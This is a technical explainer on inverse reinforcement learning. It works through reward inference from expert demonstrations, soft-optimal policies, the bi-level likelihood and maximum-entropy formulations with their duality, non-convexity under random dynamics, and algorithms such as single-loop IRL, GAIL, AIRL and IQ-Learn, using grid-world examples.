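# Inverse reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations: its bi-level structure and the limits set by demonstration coverage

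## What does inverse reinforcement learning start from, and what does it return?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from recordings of an agent's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given, and an algorithm tries out actions to learn how to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the reward is easy to write down (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but for many other tasks nobody knows how to specify it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A recording of a person scrambling an egg well carries information about what counts as doing it well. The person or machine in the recording is called the expert, each recording is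 a demonstration, and the algorithm that infers the reward is the learner.

Most methods propose a reward, compute the best behaviour under it, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the reward. The demonstrations usually cover only a small fraction of the situations that could arise. One of the field's main open concerns is how well they determine the reward in the remaining situations, and how much that matters in practice.

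### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. For example, a robot might start in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid with a charging station in the top-right corner. The nine squares are the states. The robot has four actions (up, down, left, right) in every square except the charger, where its only action is to stay.

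The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. Here every move succeeds, except that a move into the outer wall leaves the robot where it is, so all the probabilities are 0 or 1. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, the probabilities would be 0.9 and 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The reward is −1 for any action in an ordinary square, −5 for any action in the muddy centre square, and 0 for staying at the charger.

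The last two parts of the model are the horizon and the discount factor. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, and it may be finite or infinite. With an infinite horizon, a discount factor β between 0 and 1 keeps the total reward finite by weighting a reward t steps ahead βᵗ times as much as a reward now. The grid world has an infinite horizon and β = 0.9.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. A robot that goes up the left edge and then along the top reaches the charger in four moves, for a value of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.439. A four-move route through the mud has a value of −(1 + 0.9 + 4.05 + 0.729) = −6.679. The best achievable value V satisfies Bellman's equation,

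V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ],

where r is the reward, p stands for the dynamics and the sum runs over next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. The equation has exactly one solution.

The same policy has a second description, which matters more for the inverse problem. Its occupancy measure records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, defines it as

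d(s,a) = (1 − β) Σ βᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps t and the factor in front makes the entries add up to 1. For the robot on the left edge and the top, the four moves get weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729, and staying at the charger gets the remaining 0.6561. Everything else gets zero, including every action in four of the nine squares. Multiplying each weight by its reward, adding up and dividing by 1 − β gives −3.439 again. So two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every possible reward, which is why several algorithms try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

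### The inverse problem and its origins

In the inverse problem, the learner is given the states, the actions, the discount factor and a set of demonstrations, but not the reward. Kang writes the demonstrations as triples of a state, the action the expert took there and the state that followed. Methods differ in what they require about the dynamics. Some need the full table of transition probabilities, others need only a simulator or the real environment to try policies in, and offline methods have only a fixed dataset. The task is to find a reward function that explains the demonstrations. This can mean that the expert's policy is optimal under the reward or, in the statistical versions, that the reward makes the recorded actions likely.

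Either way, the learner returns a complete function. In the grid world, this function assigns a number to each of 33 state-action pairs, although an expert who always follows the left and top edges demonstrates only five of them.

The question is older than machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Kalman asked which performance indices (formulas for scoring a controller) make a given control law optimal, and gave a full answer for linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs. Economists address a similar question through structural estimation, in which they infer people's preferences from their choices to predict what they would do under different conditions. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled when Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, chose to replace engines. The paper also introduced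 an algorithm that solves the decision problem again for every trial value of the unknown parameters.

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought the problem into machine learning. Its reference list already includes Rust's work and a 1978 study of labour demand by the economist Thomas Sargent. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derived the first three algorithms for choosing among them. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumed a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and showed that a learner can perform almost as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward.

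Abbeel and Ng's result separates learning to act well from learning the right reward. Many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so a learner that only has to act well can use any reward that leads to good behaviour, while an economist who wants to know what people care about needs the right one.

### Behaviour cloning, and why one might want a reward instead

If the aim is only to act like the expert, behaviour cloning is more direct. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, without using a reward or the environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the method to Pomerleau's 1988 work on ALVINN, an early self-driving system, and defines it as choosing the policy π that maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs. On a small grid, this amounts to counting.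 If the expert passed through a square ten times and went up nine times, the cloned policy goes up with probability 0.9. If the expert never entered a square, there are no actions to count. In a larger problem, a neural network chooses actions in unvisited states by extrapolating from states that look similar.

Behaviour cloning is simple and takes little compute, so inferring a reward first needs some justification (whether it saves demonstrations is a separate statistical question). One argument is that a reward may be a much shorter description of the task than a policy. Three numbers specify the reward in the grid world: the penalties for moving and for crossing mud, and the zero at the charger. A policy must specify an action for every square, which means nearly a million actions on a grid of a thousand by a thousand, where the reward would still need only three numbers. Lecture slides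 from McGill University (2024) list the reward's succinctness as a "presupposition" of the field, which seems accurate because nothing guarantees it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of travellers' route preferences that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%, but it has 360 million parameters, so it is not succinct.

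People can also inspect a reward. An engineer who finds −5 for each step in the mud and −1 for each step elsewhere learns that the expert would take up to four extra steps to avoid one in the mud, and can object if that seems wrong. A table of actions shows only that the expert went round the mud. This advantage is clearest when the reward is linear in features that people understand, and it shrinks when the reward is a large neural network. It also depends on whether the learner has found the expert's reward or a different one that produces the same behaviour.

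The most important practical argument for learning a reward is that it can be used to train a new policy when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 criticism that a decision rule estimated in one environment is a poor guide to behaviour in another, because people's decision rules are responses to their environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so there was almost no record of how Danes behave under a low tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners value and then computed what they would do under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could raise welfare for most citizens, increase revenue and cut carbon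 dioxide emissions.

Suppose someone bricks up the top-left corner of the grid world. The cloned policy still sends the robot up from the middle of the left edge, into the bricks, at every step. A policy trained afresh on the true reward would start by going along the bottom edge. Training on a learned reward works only if that reward is accurate along the bottom edge, which no demonstration covers.

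### The soft-optimal policy

To fit a reward, the learner must predict the behaviour each candidate reward would produce. The ordinary optimal policy is awkward for this. In the grid world, going up first and going right first are equally good, so the reward does not single out one policy. Every optimal policy enters the mud with probability zero, so if the expert enters it by mistake once in a thousand runs, the true reward gives the data probability zero. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. People in the same recorded state make different choices, and a model that allows one choice per state cannot account for them. Cao and colleagues point out that the optimal policy also does not vary smoothly with the reward. An optimal robot starting from the corner always avoids the mud if the penalty is 1.01 per action, and always goes through it if the penalty is 0.99. Between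 such jumps, small changes to the reward do not change the predicted behaviour, so the gradient is zero and cannot guide a fitting algorithm.

The common remedy is to add a bonus for randomness. The agent now maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Write Q(s,a) for the reward of taking action a in state s plus the discounted value, bonuses included, of continuing in the best way afterwards. In each state the agent then chooses probabilities to maximise the average of Q plus λ times the entropy. That expression is strictly concave in the probabilities, so it has a single maximum, at

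π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ),

with the sum running over all actions b available in s. This is the softmax formula, and the policy it gives is the soft-optimal policy. Better actions are likelier, but none has zero probability. The ratio between the probabilities of two actions is the exponential of the difference between their Q values, divided by λ. A large λ flattens the choice towards pure chance, and as λ approaches zero the policy approaches an ordinary optimal one.

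With λ = 0.5 in the grid world, a robot in the middle of the left edge goes up with probability about 0.64 and into the mud, which was impossible before, with probability about 0.0006. The rest of the time it wastes a step by turning back or bumping into the wall. At the start it is equally likely to go up or right, which settles the earlier tie.

The formula defines a single policy only if there is a single Q to put into it, and Q depends on itself through the value of future states. Kang proves that Q is unique by taking any two guesses at it and updating both with the soft Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ) instead of the maximum. The rewards are the same in both updates and cancel, the log-sum never enlarges the biggest gap between its inputs, and the discount multiplies that gap by β. After k rounds the two guesses differ by at most βᵏ times their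 original distance, so all starting points converge on the same Q. The ordinary Bellman equation also has this property, but its maximum can leave ties between actions. With the entropy bonus, the policy is a softmax of Q, so the unique Q gives exactly one policy.

Economists had reached the same formula from a different model of behaviour. In their model, the agent always picks the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that only the agent sees. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look random to the researcher, with softmax probabilities. Kang shows that, once the scales match, the two models produce identical distributions of recorded behaviour, so researchers could not tell them apart with any number of demonstrations. Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, since it is not clear why anyone should care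 about the entropy of their own policy. The choice between the models makes no difference when fitting a reward, but both assume a specific pattern of mistakes that a real expert may not follow.

Each reward leads to exactly one soft-optimal policy, so it also determines a single probability for the demonstrations. This probability changes smoothly with the reward, and an odd choice by the expert does not make it zero. The learner can therefore adjust the reward in small steps that make the demonstrations more probable, but it must solve for Q again after each step.

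## How is a reward fitted by one optimisation inside another?

A learner can judge a candidate reward only by the behaviour that reward produces, and finding that behaviour means solving a decision problem. Researchers therefore usually pose inverse reinforcement learning as a bi-level problem, in which one optimisation is nested inside another. The inner problem finds the best policy for a given reward, and the outer problem adjusts the reward so that this policy fits the demonstrations.

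Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give the version closest to ordinary statistics. Write r(s,a;θ) for a reward with adjustable parameters θ, which could be two penalties or the millions of weights in a neural network. The outer problem is to choose θ to maximise

L(θ) = E_expert [ Σ βᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where π_θ is the solution of the inner problem, the policy π that maximises

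E_π [ Σ βᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) + H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

E_expert averages over the expert's trajectories, and E_π averages over the trajectories that π would produce. L(θ) is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, with later actions discounted. The inner problem includes the entropy bonus with λ = 1, so its solution is the soft-optimal policy. That policy is unique, so L(θ) has a definite value.

The probability of a whole trajectory also includes the transition probabilities, which do not depend on θ and so drop out of the outer problem. The dynamics still matter, because a soft-optimal policy depends on where each action leads. The objective is similar to that of behaviour cloning, except that the learned policy must be soft-optimal for some reward in the learner's class, whereas behaviour cloning allows any policy its model can represent.

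### One state and two actions

The smallest example has one state, two actions and a single decision. Action A has reward θ and action B has reward 0. (Only the difference between them affects the choice, so fixing B at 0 loses nothing.) The expert faced this decision ten times and chose A eight times. The inner problem has an immediate solution, since the softmax formula gives A the probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), a function known as the sigmoid. The average log-likelihood is

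L(θ) = 0.8 log σ(θ) + 0.2 log(1 − σ(θ)).

Its gradient is 0.8 − σ(θ), which is how often the expert chose A minus how often the learner's policy would. Starting from θ = 0 and taking steps of size 1, the learner adds the gradient to θ each time:

| Steps taken | θ | Learner's probability of A | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.574 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.628 | 0.172 |
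| 3 | 0.697 | 0.668 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 1.213 | 0.771 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1.358 | 0.795 | 0.005 |

The gradient is zero when σ(θ) = 0.8, at θ = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. This value depends on the assumed entropy bonus. With λ = 0.5, the same ten choices would give a reward of about 0.69, because a less random agent needs a smaller reward difference to choose A eight times in ten.

If the expert had chosen A all ten times, the gradient would be 1 − σ(θ). This is positive for every θ, so the estimate would grow without bound.

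### The outer gradient

With more than one decision, the gradient has the same form, but the learner's half of it takes much more work. Zeng and colleagues derive it by writing the log-probability of an action as a difference of values. In the softmax formula, log π_θ(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b) is the soft value of the state. Q(s,a) is itself the reward r(s,a;θ) plus β times the average soft value of the next state. So on average, step t of an expert trajectory contributes

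βᵗ [ r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) + βV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ].

In the sum over all steps, the βV(s₁) from the first step cancels the −βV(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

L(θ) = E_expert [ Σ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ] − E[ V(s₀) ].

The likelihood is therefore high when the expert's return under the candidate reward, including entropy bonuses, is close to the best that any policy could achieve.

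The gradient of the first term is easy. For the second, a small change in θ affects V(s₀) directly, by changing the rewards along the way, and indirectly, by changing the policy. The indirect effect is zero to first order because the policy already maximises the soft value, and small departures from a maximum make almost no difference. In symbols, ∇V(s) is the average of ∇Q(s,a) over the policy's actions, and ∇Q(s,a) is ∇r(s,a;θ) plus β times the average of ∇V at the next state. Substituting one into the other again and again gives

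∇L(θ) = E_expert [ Σ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ] − E_π_θ [ Σ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ;θ) ].

The gradient of the outer objective is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients along the expert's trajectories, minus the same quantity along the learner's. If the reward has a separate parameter for each state-action pair, the gradient's entry for a pair is the expert's occupancy measure minus the learner's, all divided by 1 − β. Each outer step therefore raises the reward for pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and lowers it for pairs the expert visits less often.

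The demonstrations supply the first average. The second is taken over trajectories of π_θ, which the learner does not know until it has solved the inner problem for the current θ. Each outer step changes θ and therefore π_θ, so the inner problem must be solved again. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, do the calculation in two passes. A backward pass from the last time step computes Q, V and the policy. A forward pass from the initial state then spreads probability along the policy's choices to find how often the policy visits each state.

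With an infinite horizon, the learner has to repeat the backward update until Q converges. For β = 0.9, cutting the error by a factor of a million takes about 130 rounds for each outer step. This is quick on a grid of nine squares, but in a large state space it takes up most of the computation. Later algorithms therefore interleave the two problems instead of solving the inner one fully at each outer step.

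### The gradient in the grid world

Suppose the grid world's reward has two unknown weights, one applied to every action in an ordinary square and the other to every action in the mud, and the learner fixes the charger's reward at 0. The expert again takes the left and top edges. That route had a value of −3.439 at −1 per action, so its discounted count of ordinary actions is 3.439, and its count of mud actions is 0.

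Suppose the learner starts at the true weights, −1 and −5, with λ = 0.5. The soft-optimal policy wastes some steps, so its discounted counts are about 5.06 ordinary actions and 0.0007 mud actions. The gradient is proportional to the expert's counts minus these, which gives −1.62 and −0.0007. The first outer step moves away from the true reward by making the weight on ordinary actions more negative. This happens because the soft-optimal policy makes frequent mistakes at the true weights, so a larger penalty per step better fits an expert who makes none.

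The weights never converge, for the same reason as with ten choices out of ten. Larger penalties bring the learner's count closer to 3.439, but every soft-optimal policy makes some mistakes, so the counts never match exactly. As the penalties grow, the fitted policy takes the bottom edge half the time, although the expert never does. The two routes have identical counts, so they receive the same reward whatever values the two weights take.

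### Other outer objectives

Most bi-level problems have a gradient that is harder to compute than the likelihood's. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, allow the outer objective to be any smooth function of the reward parameters and the policy. The gradient then needs a term for how the policy responds to the reward. The standard formula for that term inverts a matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective, which is hard to estimate from sampled trajectories. The likelihood doesn't need this term because it reduces to a soft value, which does not change to first order when the policy changes.

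*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two nested problems but uses the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's as the outer loss. Its algorithm has to differentiate through the policy updates. The paper argues that this loss measures a reward by the policy it leads to, while the maximum-entropy loss is a direct function of the reward. The contrast seems overdrawn, since L(θ) also scores how well the trained policy matches the expert's actions. *BC-IRL* actually differs in using another measure of mismatch and in limiting the number of gradient steps in the inner loop.

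### Maximum entropy

The best-known route to this formulation started from matching the expert's features rather than from likelihood. Abbeel and Ng had shown that, if the reward is linear in the features, a learner whose expected feature totals equal the expert's collects the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. But many policies can have the same totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's totals. This distribution favours some paths over others only as far as the match requires.

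In the maximum-entropy model with deterministic dynamics, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely. The paper illustrates this with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A simpler model applies the softmax formula to ordinary optimal values, which are equal for the two possible first moves. It therefore gives 50% to the separate path and 25% to each of the others. The soft value corrects for this because two equally good continuations add log 2 to the value of the place where they divide, which doubles the odds of going there.

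Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. The reward was linear in 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The model's most likely route shared at least 90% of its distance with the route the driver took on 53.0% of the 7,403 test trips. The best competing method did so on 50.8%, so the gain was statistically significant but small. Predicting the fastest route did so on 43.1%.

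Maximising the entropy of trajectories causes a problem when the dynamics are random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits this entropy into a part from the agent's choices and a part from the environment's randomness. A learner that maximises the total would have a reason to seek out slippery squares in a grid world, because slipping makes its path less predictable. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as a bonus for entering highly random regions. The 2008 paper avoided the problem by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

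Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) replaced the total entropy with the causal entropy, the sum of the entropies of the action choices, each conditioned only on what the agent knows at the time. This is the entropy bonus in the inner problem above. With deterministic dynamics the environment adds no randomness, so the 2008 and 2010 models are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

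Ziebart and colleagues also justified preferring the highest entropy by showing that the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case penalty when an opponent may choose any behaviour with the observed feature totals. The penalty is −log of the probability the learner gave to each action. In a simulated test, they recorded five noisy attempts to hover a helicopter, each 100 time steps long. No cost function made these flights optimal, and a rival method that looked for one did badly. The controller computed from the maximum-entropy cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost, and often better.

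### Why the two formulations agree

For linear rewards, maximum entropy with feature matching and maximum likelihood are two sides of one problem. Let φ(s,a) be the list of features. The maximum-entropy problem is to choose the policy with the largest discounted causal entropy H(π), subject to

E_π [ Σ βᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ] = E_expert [ Σ βᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The usual way to handle such constraints is to attach a multiplier to each one, which acts as a price for violating it. Collecting the multipliers in a list θ gives the Lagrangian

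H(π) + θ · ( E_π [ Σ βᵗ φ ] − E_expert [ Σ βᵗ φ ] ).

For a fixed θ, the expert's term in the Lagrangian is constant. The other terms are the entropy and the expected discounted total of θ·φ(s,a), so maximising over π is the inner problem for the linear reward θ·φ. The maximum of these terms is E[V(s₀)], so the maximised Lagrangian is E[V(s₀)] minus the expert's total reward. This difference is −L(θ), and the dual problem minimises it over θ, which maximises the likelihood. The multipliers are the reward weights, and the outer gradient is the remaining gap between the learner's features and the expert's.

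The two-action example has one feature, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Only one policy matches it, the one that chooses A with probability 0.8. Its entropy is 0.50, and the average log-likelihood at θ = ln 4 is −0.50, so the two optimal values differ only in sign. With a third action C whose feature is also 0, matching leaves a probability of 0.2 to divide between B and C. Maximising entropy gives them 0.1 each, even if the expert chose B both times it did not choose A. The multiplier rises to ln 8, about 2.08, because A must now outweigh two alternatives.

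Zeng, Li and colleagues prove this duality for the infinite-horizon discounted problem. The 2008 paper had argued for the link with likelihood using an approximate distribution over paths. The 2010 proof, for a finite horizon, requires that some policy can match the features and that the matching policy gives every action a positive probability. An expert who makes the same choice ten times out of ten violates the second condition, which is why the multiplier grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues suggest allowing for sampling error in the expert's feature averages, which amounts to penalising large weights and keeps the estimate finite.

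The duality also shows why linear rewards are easier to fit. With a linear reward, the Lagrangian for any fixed policy is linear in θ, up to a constant. −L(θ) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, so it is convex. L(θ) is therefore concave, and any point where its gradient is zero is a global maximum. This is not guaranteed for a neural-network reward, although the gradient formula still holds.

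The same argument leads to the min-max form. The Lagrangian does not need the reward to be linear, so θ·φ can be replaced by any reward r in a chosen class:

minimise over r, maximise over π: E_π [ Σ βᵗ r ] + H(π) − E_expert [ Σ βᵗ r ].

Adversarial methods train a policy and a reward against each other. The inner optimisation trains the policy to earn a higher return than the expert under the current reward, and the outer optimisation adjusts the reward to make the policy's advantage over the expert as small as possible.

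### Random dynamics and finite data

The derivation of L(θ) used an average over everything the expert might do and everything that might happen as a result. A real learner has a finite set of recordings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what changes. They work with a finite horizon and no discounting. For any reward r and any single demonstration,

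−λ Σ log π_r(aₜ|sₜ) = [ J(r) − Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] + Σ δₜ.

The left-hand side is the likelihood loss for that demonstration, where π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r. The square bracket is its min-max loss, where J(r) is the best expected total, entropy bonuses included. The last term is a sum of surprises, with

δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ ].

Each δₜ measures luck, meaning how much better the next state turned out to be than the agent could have expected when it acted. A similar term covers the draw of the starting state.

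Luck averages to zero, so with unlimited data the two losses differ only by the factor λ, and the same rewards minimise both. This also holds for finite data if the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, because no demonstration then involves luck. If the dynamics are random, the luck in a finite sample rarely cancels. Its size also depends on the reward, which determines how much better one state is than another, so minimising the two losses can give different rewards.

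The min-max loss remains convex as a function of the reward in every case, since it is still a maximum of straight-line functions. The likelihood loss need not be. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with an example that has two states, x and y, two actions, a and b, and two decisions. The agent starts in x. Action a leads to y for certain, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. The first decision pays nothing. At the second, action a pays θx in state x and θy in state y, and action b pays 0. There is one demonstration, in which the expert chose b, landed in y and chose a. The table gives the losses for two rewards and for the reward halfway between them, with λ = 1:

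| (θx, θy) | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.292 | 0.346 | 0.946 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.480 | 0.426 | 1.054 |
| (−1, 3), halfway | 1.643 | 0.275 | 1.368 |

The likelihood loss is higher halfway between the two rewards than at either of them, so it is not convex. An algorithm that only moves downhill may stop on the wrong side of the ridge between them. The ridge is caused by the luck term, which here equals half of V(y) minus half of V(x). Soft values are convex functions of the reward, but V(x) enters with a minus sign, so its contribution is concave.

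The rewards in this example are linear in θx and θy, but the result is consistent with the statement by Zeng, Li and colleagues that the likelihood problem is concave for linear rewards. (They maximise the likelihood where the later paper minimises its negative, so concave in one corresponds to convex in the other.) Their 2022 paper defines L(θ) as an expectation over the expert's trajectories, which amounts to unlimited data, and the cancellation between successive values relies on that expectation. The claim also holds for finite data when the dynamics are deterministic, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it still holds when only the starting state is random. It does not hold in general when the data are finite and the transitions are random.

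The 2022 algorithm is derived from the likelihood, but on finite data with random dynamics it follows the gradient of the convex min-max loss. Each update sums the reward gradient along a recorded expert trajectory and subtracts the same sum along a trajectory from the learner's policy. When the inner problem is solved, the average of this update over the recordings is a descent step on that loss.

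Ziebart and colleagues had already met the problem in 2008. In a footnote, they describe the log-likelihood for random dynamics as non-convex and suggest running the fitted policy in the model to improve the estimated feature totals. Their first 2010 condition concerns the same issue, since chance events in the sample can make the expert's totals impossible to match. Suppose the grid robot's wheels slip one time in ten and leave it where it was. A four-move run has a 66% chance of containing no slip, and its discounted count of ordinary actions is then 3.439. Every policy that avoids the mud has a higher average count, because some of its runs include slips, which add moves.

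The min-max loss avoids the ridges, but it may not make the best use of the data when the dynamics are random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that likelihood fitting could be more accurate in that case if the expert is soft-optimal. It is still an open question whether any algorithm can be both as accurate as possible and fast to compute, even for small tables of states and actions.

The second part of the theorem connects the min-max form to behaviour cloning. Suppose a policy π gives every action a positive probability, and the reward is r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). The soft value of every state is then zero, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The agent therefore has no reason to plan ahead, and its soft-optimal policy is π itself. Min-max fitting over all rewards of this kind is thus the same as fitting π directly by maximum likelihood,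 for finite data and any dynamics. Because the calculation doesn't use the dynamics, retraining on such a reward after the environment changes returns the same policy, and the robot in the grid world would keep driving into the bricked-up corner.

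## How do algorithms avoid solving the inner problem in full each time?

A learner that follows the likelihood gradient exactly has to solve the planning problem again after every change to the reward. A simulated walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, so its states can't all be listed in a table. Finding the best policy for each reward therefore takes a complete reinforcement learning run, often with millions of simulated steps, and a thousand reward updates require a thousand runs.

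Solving the inner problem from scratch after each reward update mostly repeats earlier work, because a small change to the reward changes the soft-optimal policy only slightly. The previous policy is therefore usually a good starting point for the next one.

### One policy step for each reward step

The single-loop algorithm of Zeng, Li and colleagues keeps one reward, with parameters θₖ, and one policy πₖ. Round k has four steps:

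1. Evaluate the policy. Compute Qₖ(s,a), the expected discounted reward, entropy bonuses included, of taking action a in state s and then following πₖ, which need not be the best policy.
2. Improve the policy once, by making πₖ₊₁(a|s) proportional to exp Qₖ(s,a).
3. Take one expert trajectory from the demonstrations and generate one learner trajectory with πₖ₊₁.
4. Estimate the outer gradient from these two trajectories, multiply it by a step size α and add the result to θₖ.

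If the reward stopped changing, repeating the first two steps would lead to the soft-optimal policy. But the reward changes in every round, so the learner's trajectory comes from a policy that lags behind, and the gradient estimate is biased. The proof tracks this lag through eₖ, the largest difference between Qₖ and the soft-optimal Q for the same reward. It satisfies

eₖ ≤ β eₖ₋₁ + 2L‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖,

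where L limits how fast the soft-optimal Q can change with θ. Each policy step shrinks the lag by the factor β, and each reward step adds to it. If the reward steps add at most d per round, the lag settles at or below d/(1 − β), which is 10d for β = 0.9.

This is why the reward must change more slowly than the policy. The error in any log-probability is at most twice the lag, so with d = 0.01 every action probability is within a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, of its soft-optimal value. With d = 0.5 the bound allows a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the learner could be comparing the expert with a policy that barely reflects the current reward.

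Very small reward steps also slow the reward's progress toward a good value. Zeng, Li and colleagues fix the total number of rounds K in advance and set α proportional to K^(−σ), with σ between 0 and 1. The lag then contributes an error of order K^(−σ), and the slow progress contributes one of order K^(−(1−σ)). These errors balance at σ = 1/2, where the average squared length of the gradient over the K rounds and the average of the largest error in log π are both of order K^(−1/2). Cutting the bound on the squared gradient by a factor of ten therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

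The theorem assumes that the reward's gradient with respect to θ is bounded and changes smoothly. It also assumes that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the effect of its starting point fades exponentially fast. The grid world violates this second assumption because the robot never leaves the charger. The theorem also requires the learner to compute Qₖ exactly. The robot experiments instead used a few updates of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains one neural network to estimate Q and another to choose actions, and the guarantee does not cover that version. Even where the guarantee applies, it ensures only that the gradient vanishes. With unlimited data, this identifies the best fit for a linear reward but not for a neural network.

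### A classifier in place of a reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, also interleaves the two problems, but its reward comes from a discriminator, a neural network classifier trained to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The reward is higher for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The policy takes a few gradient steps to increase this reward, and then the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour.

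In GAIL, the best possible discriminator assigns each state-action pair a probability d_E/(d_E + d_π) of coming from the expert, where d_E and d_π are the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. If the expert visits a pair twice as often as the learner, this probability is 2/3. Once the learner matches the expert, it is 1/2 for every pair they visit. The final discriminator therefore gives the same reward for everything the expert does, and cannot train a new policy from scratch. GAIL saves computation by not learning a reward that still describes the task after training.

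Solving the inner problem only partly also makes learning less steady. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this instability to rewards that only indicate how to correct the current policy, combined with policies that are never optimal for any of those rewards. A discriminator that is too accurate worsens the instability because it gives nearly everything the learner does the same low score, so the learner can't tell how to improve. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, GAIL's results depended heavily on how many training steps the discriminator took for each policy step.

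Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), tries to recover a usable reward from the same adversarial setup. Its discriminator has the form exp f/(exp f + π(a|s)), where f is the function to be learned. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator equals 1/2, so f equals log π(a|s). A reward of this form leads back to the same policy whatever the dynamics. AIRL therefore splits f into parts and can restrict the reward part to depend on the state alone, though Diwan and colleagues consider the result still entangled with the policy. AIRL is also hard to train, and Zeng, Li and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it performed badly even after considerable tuning.

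### One function for the reward and the policy

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues published in 2021, removes the inner problem by changing the unknown. The learner adjusts Q directly, the policy is the softmax of Q, and the reward follows from running the soft Bellman equation backwards:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b).

Any table of Q values is the soft-optimal Q for the reward that this formula gives, so the algorithm has no inner problem left to solve.

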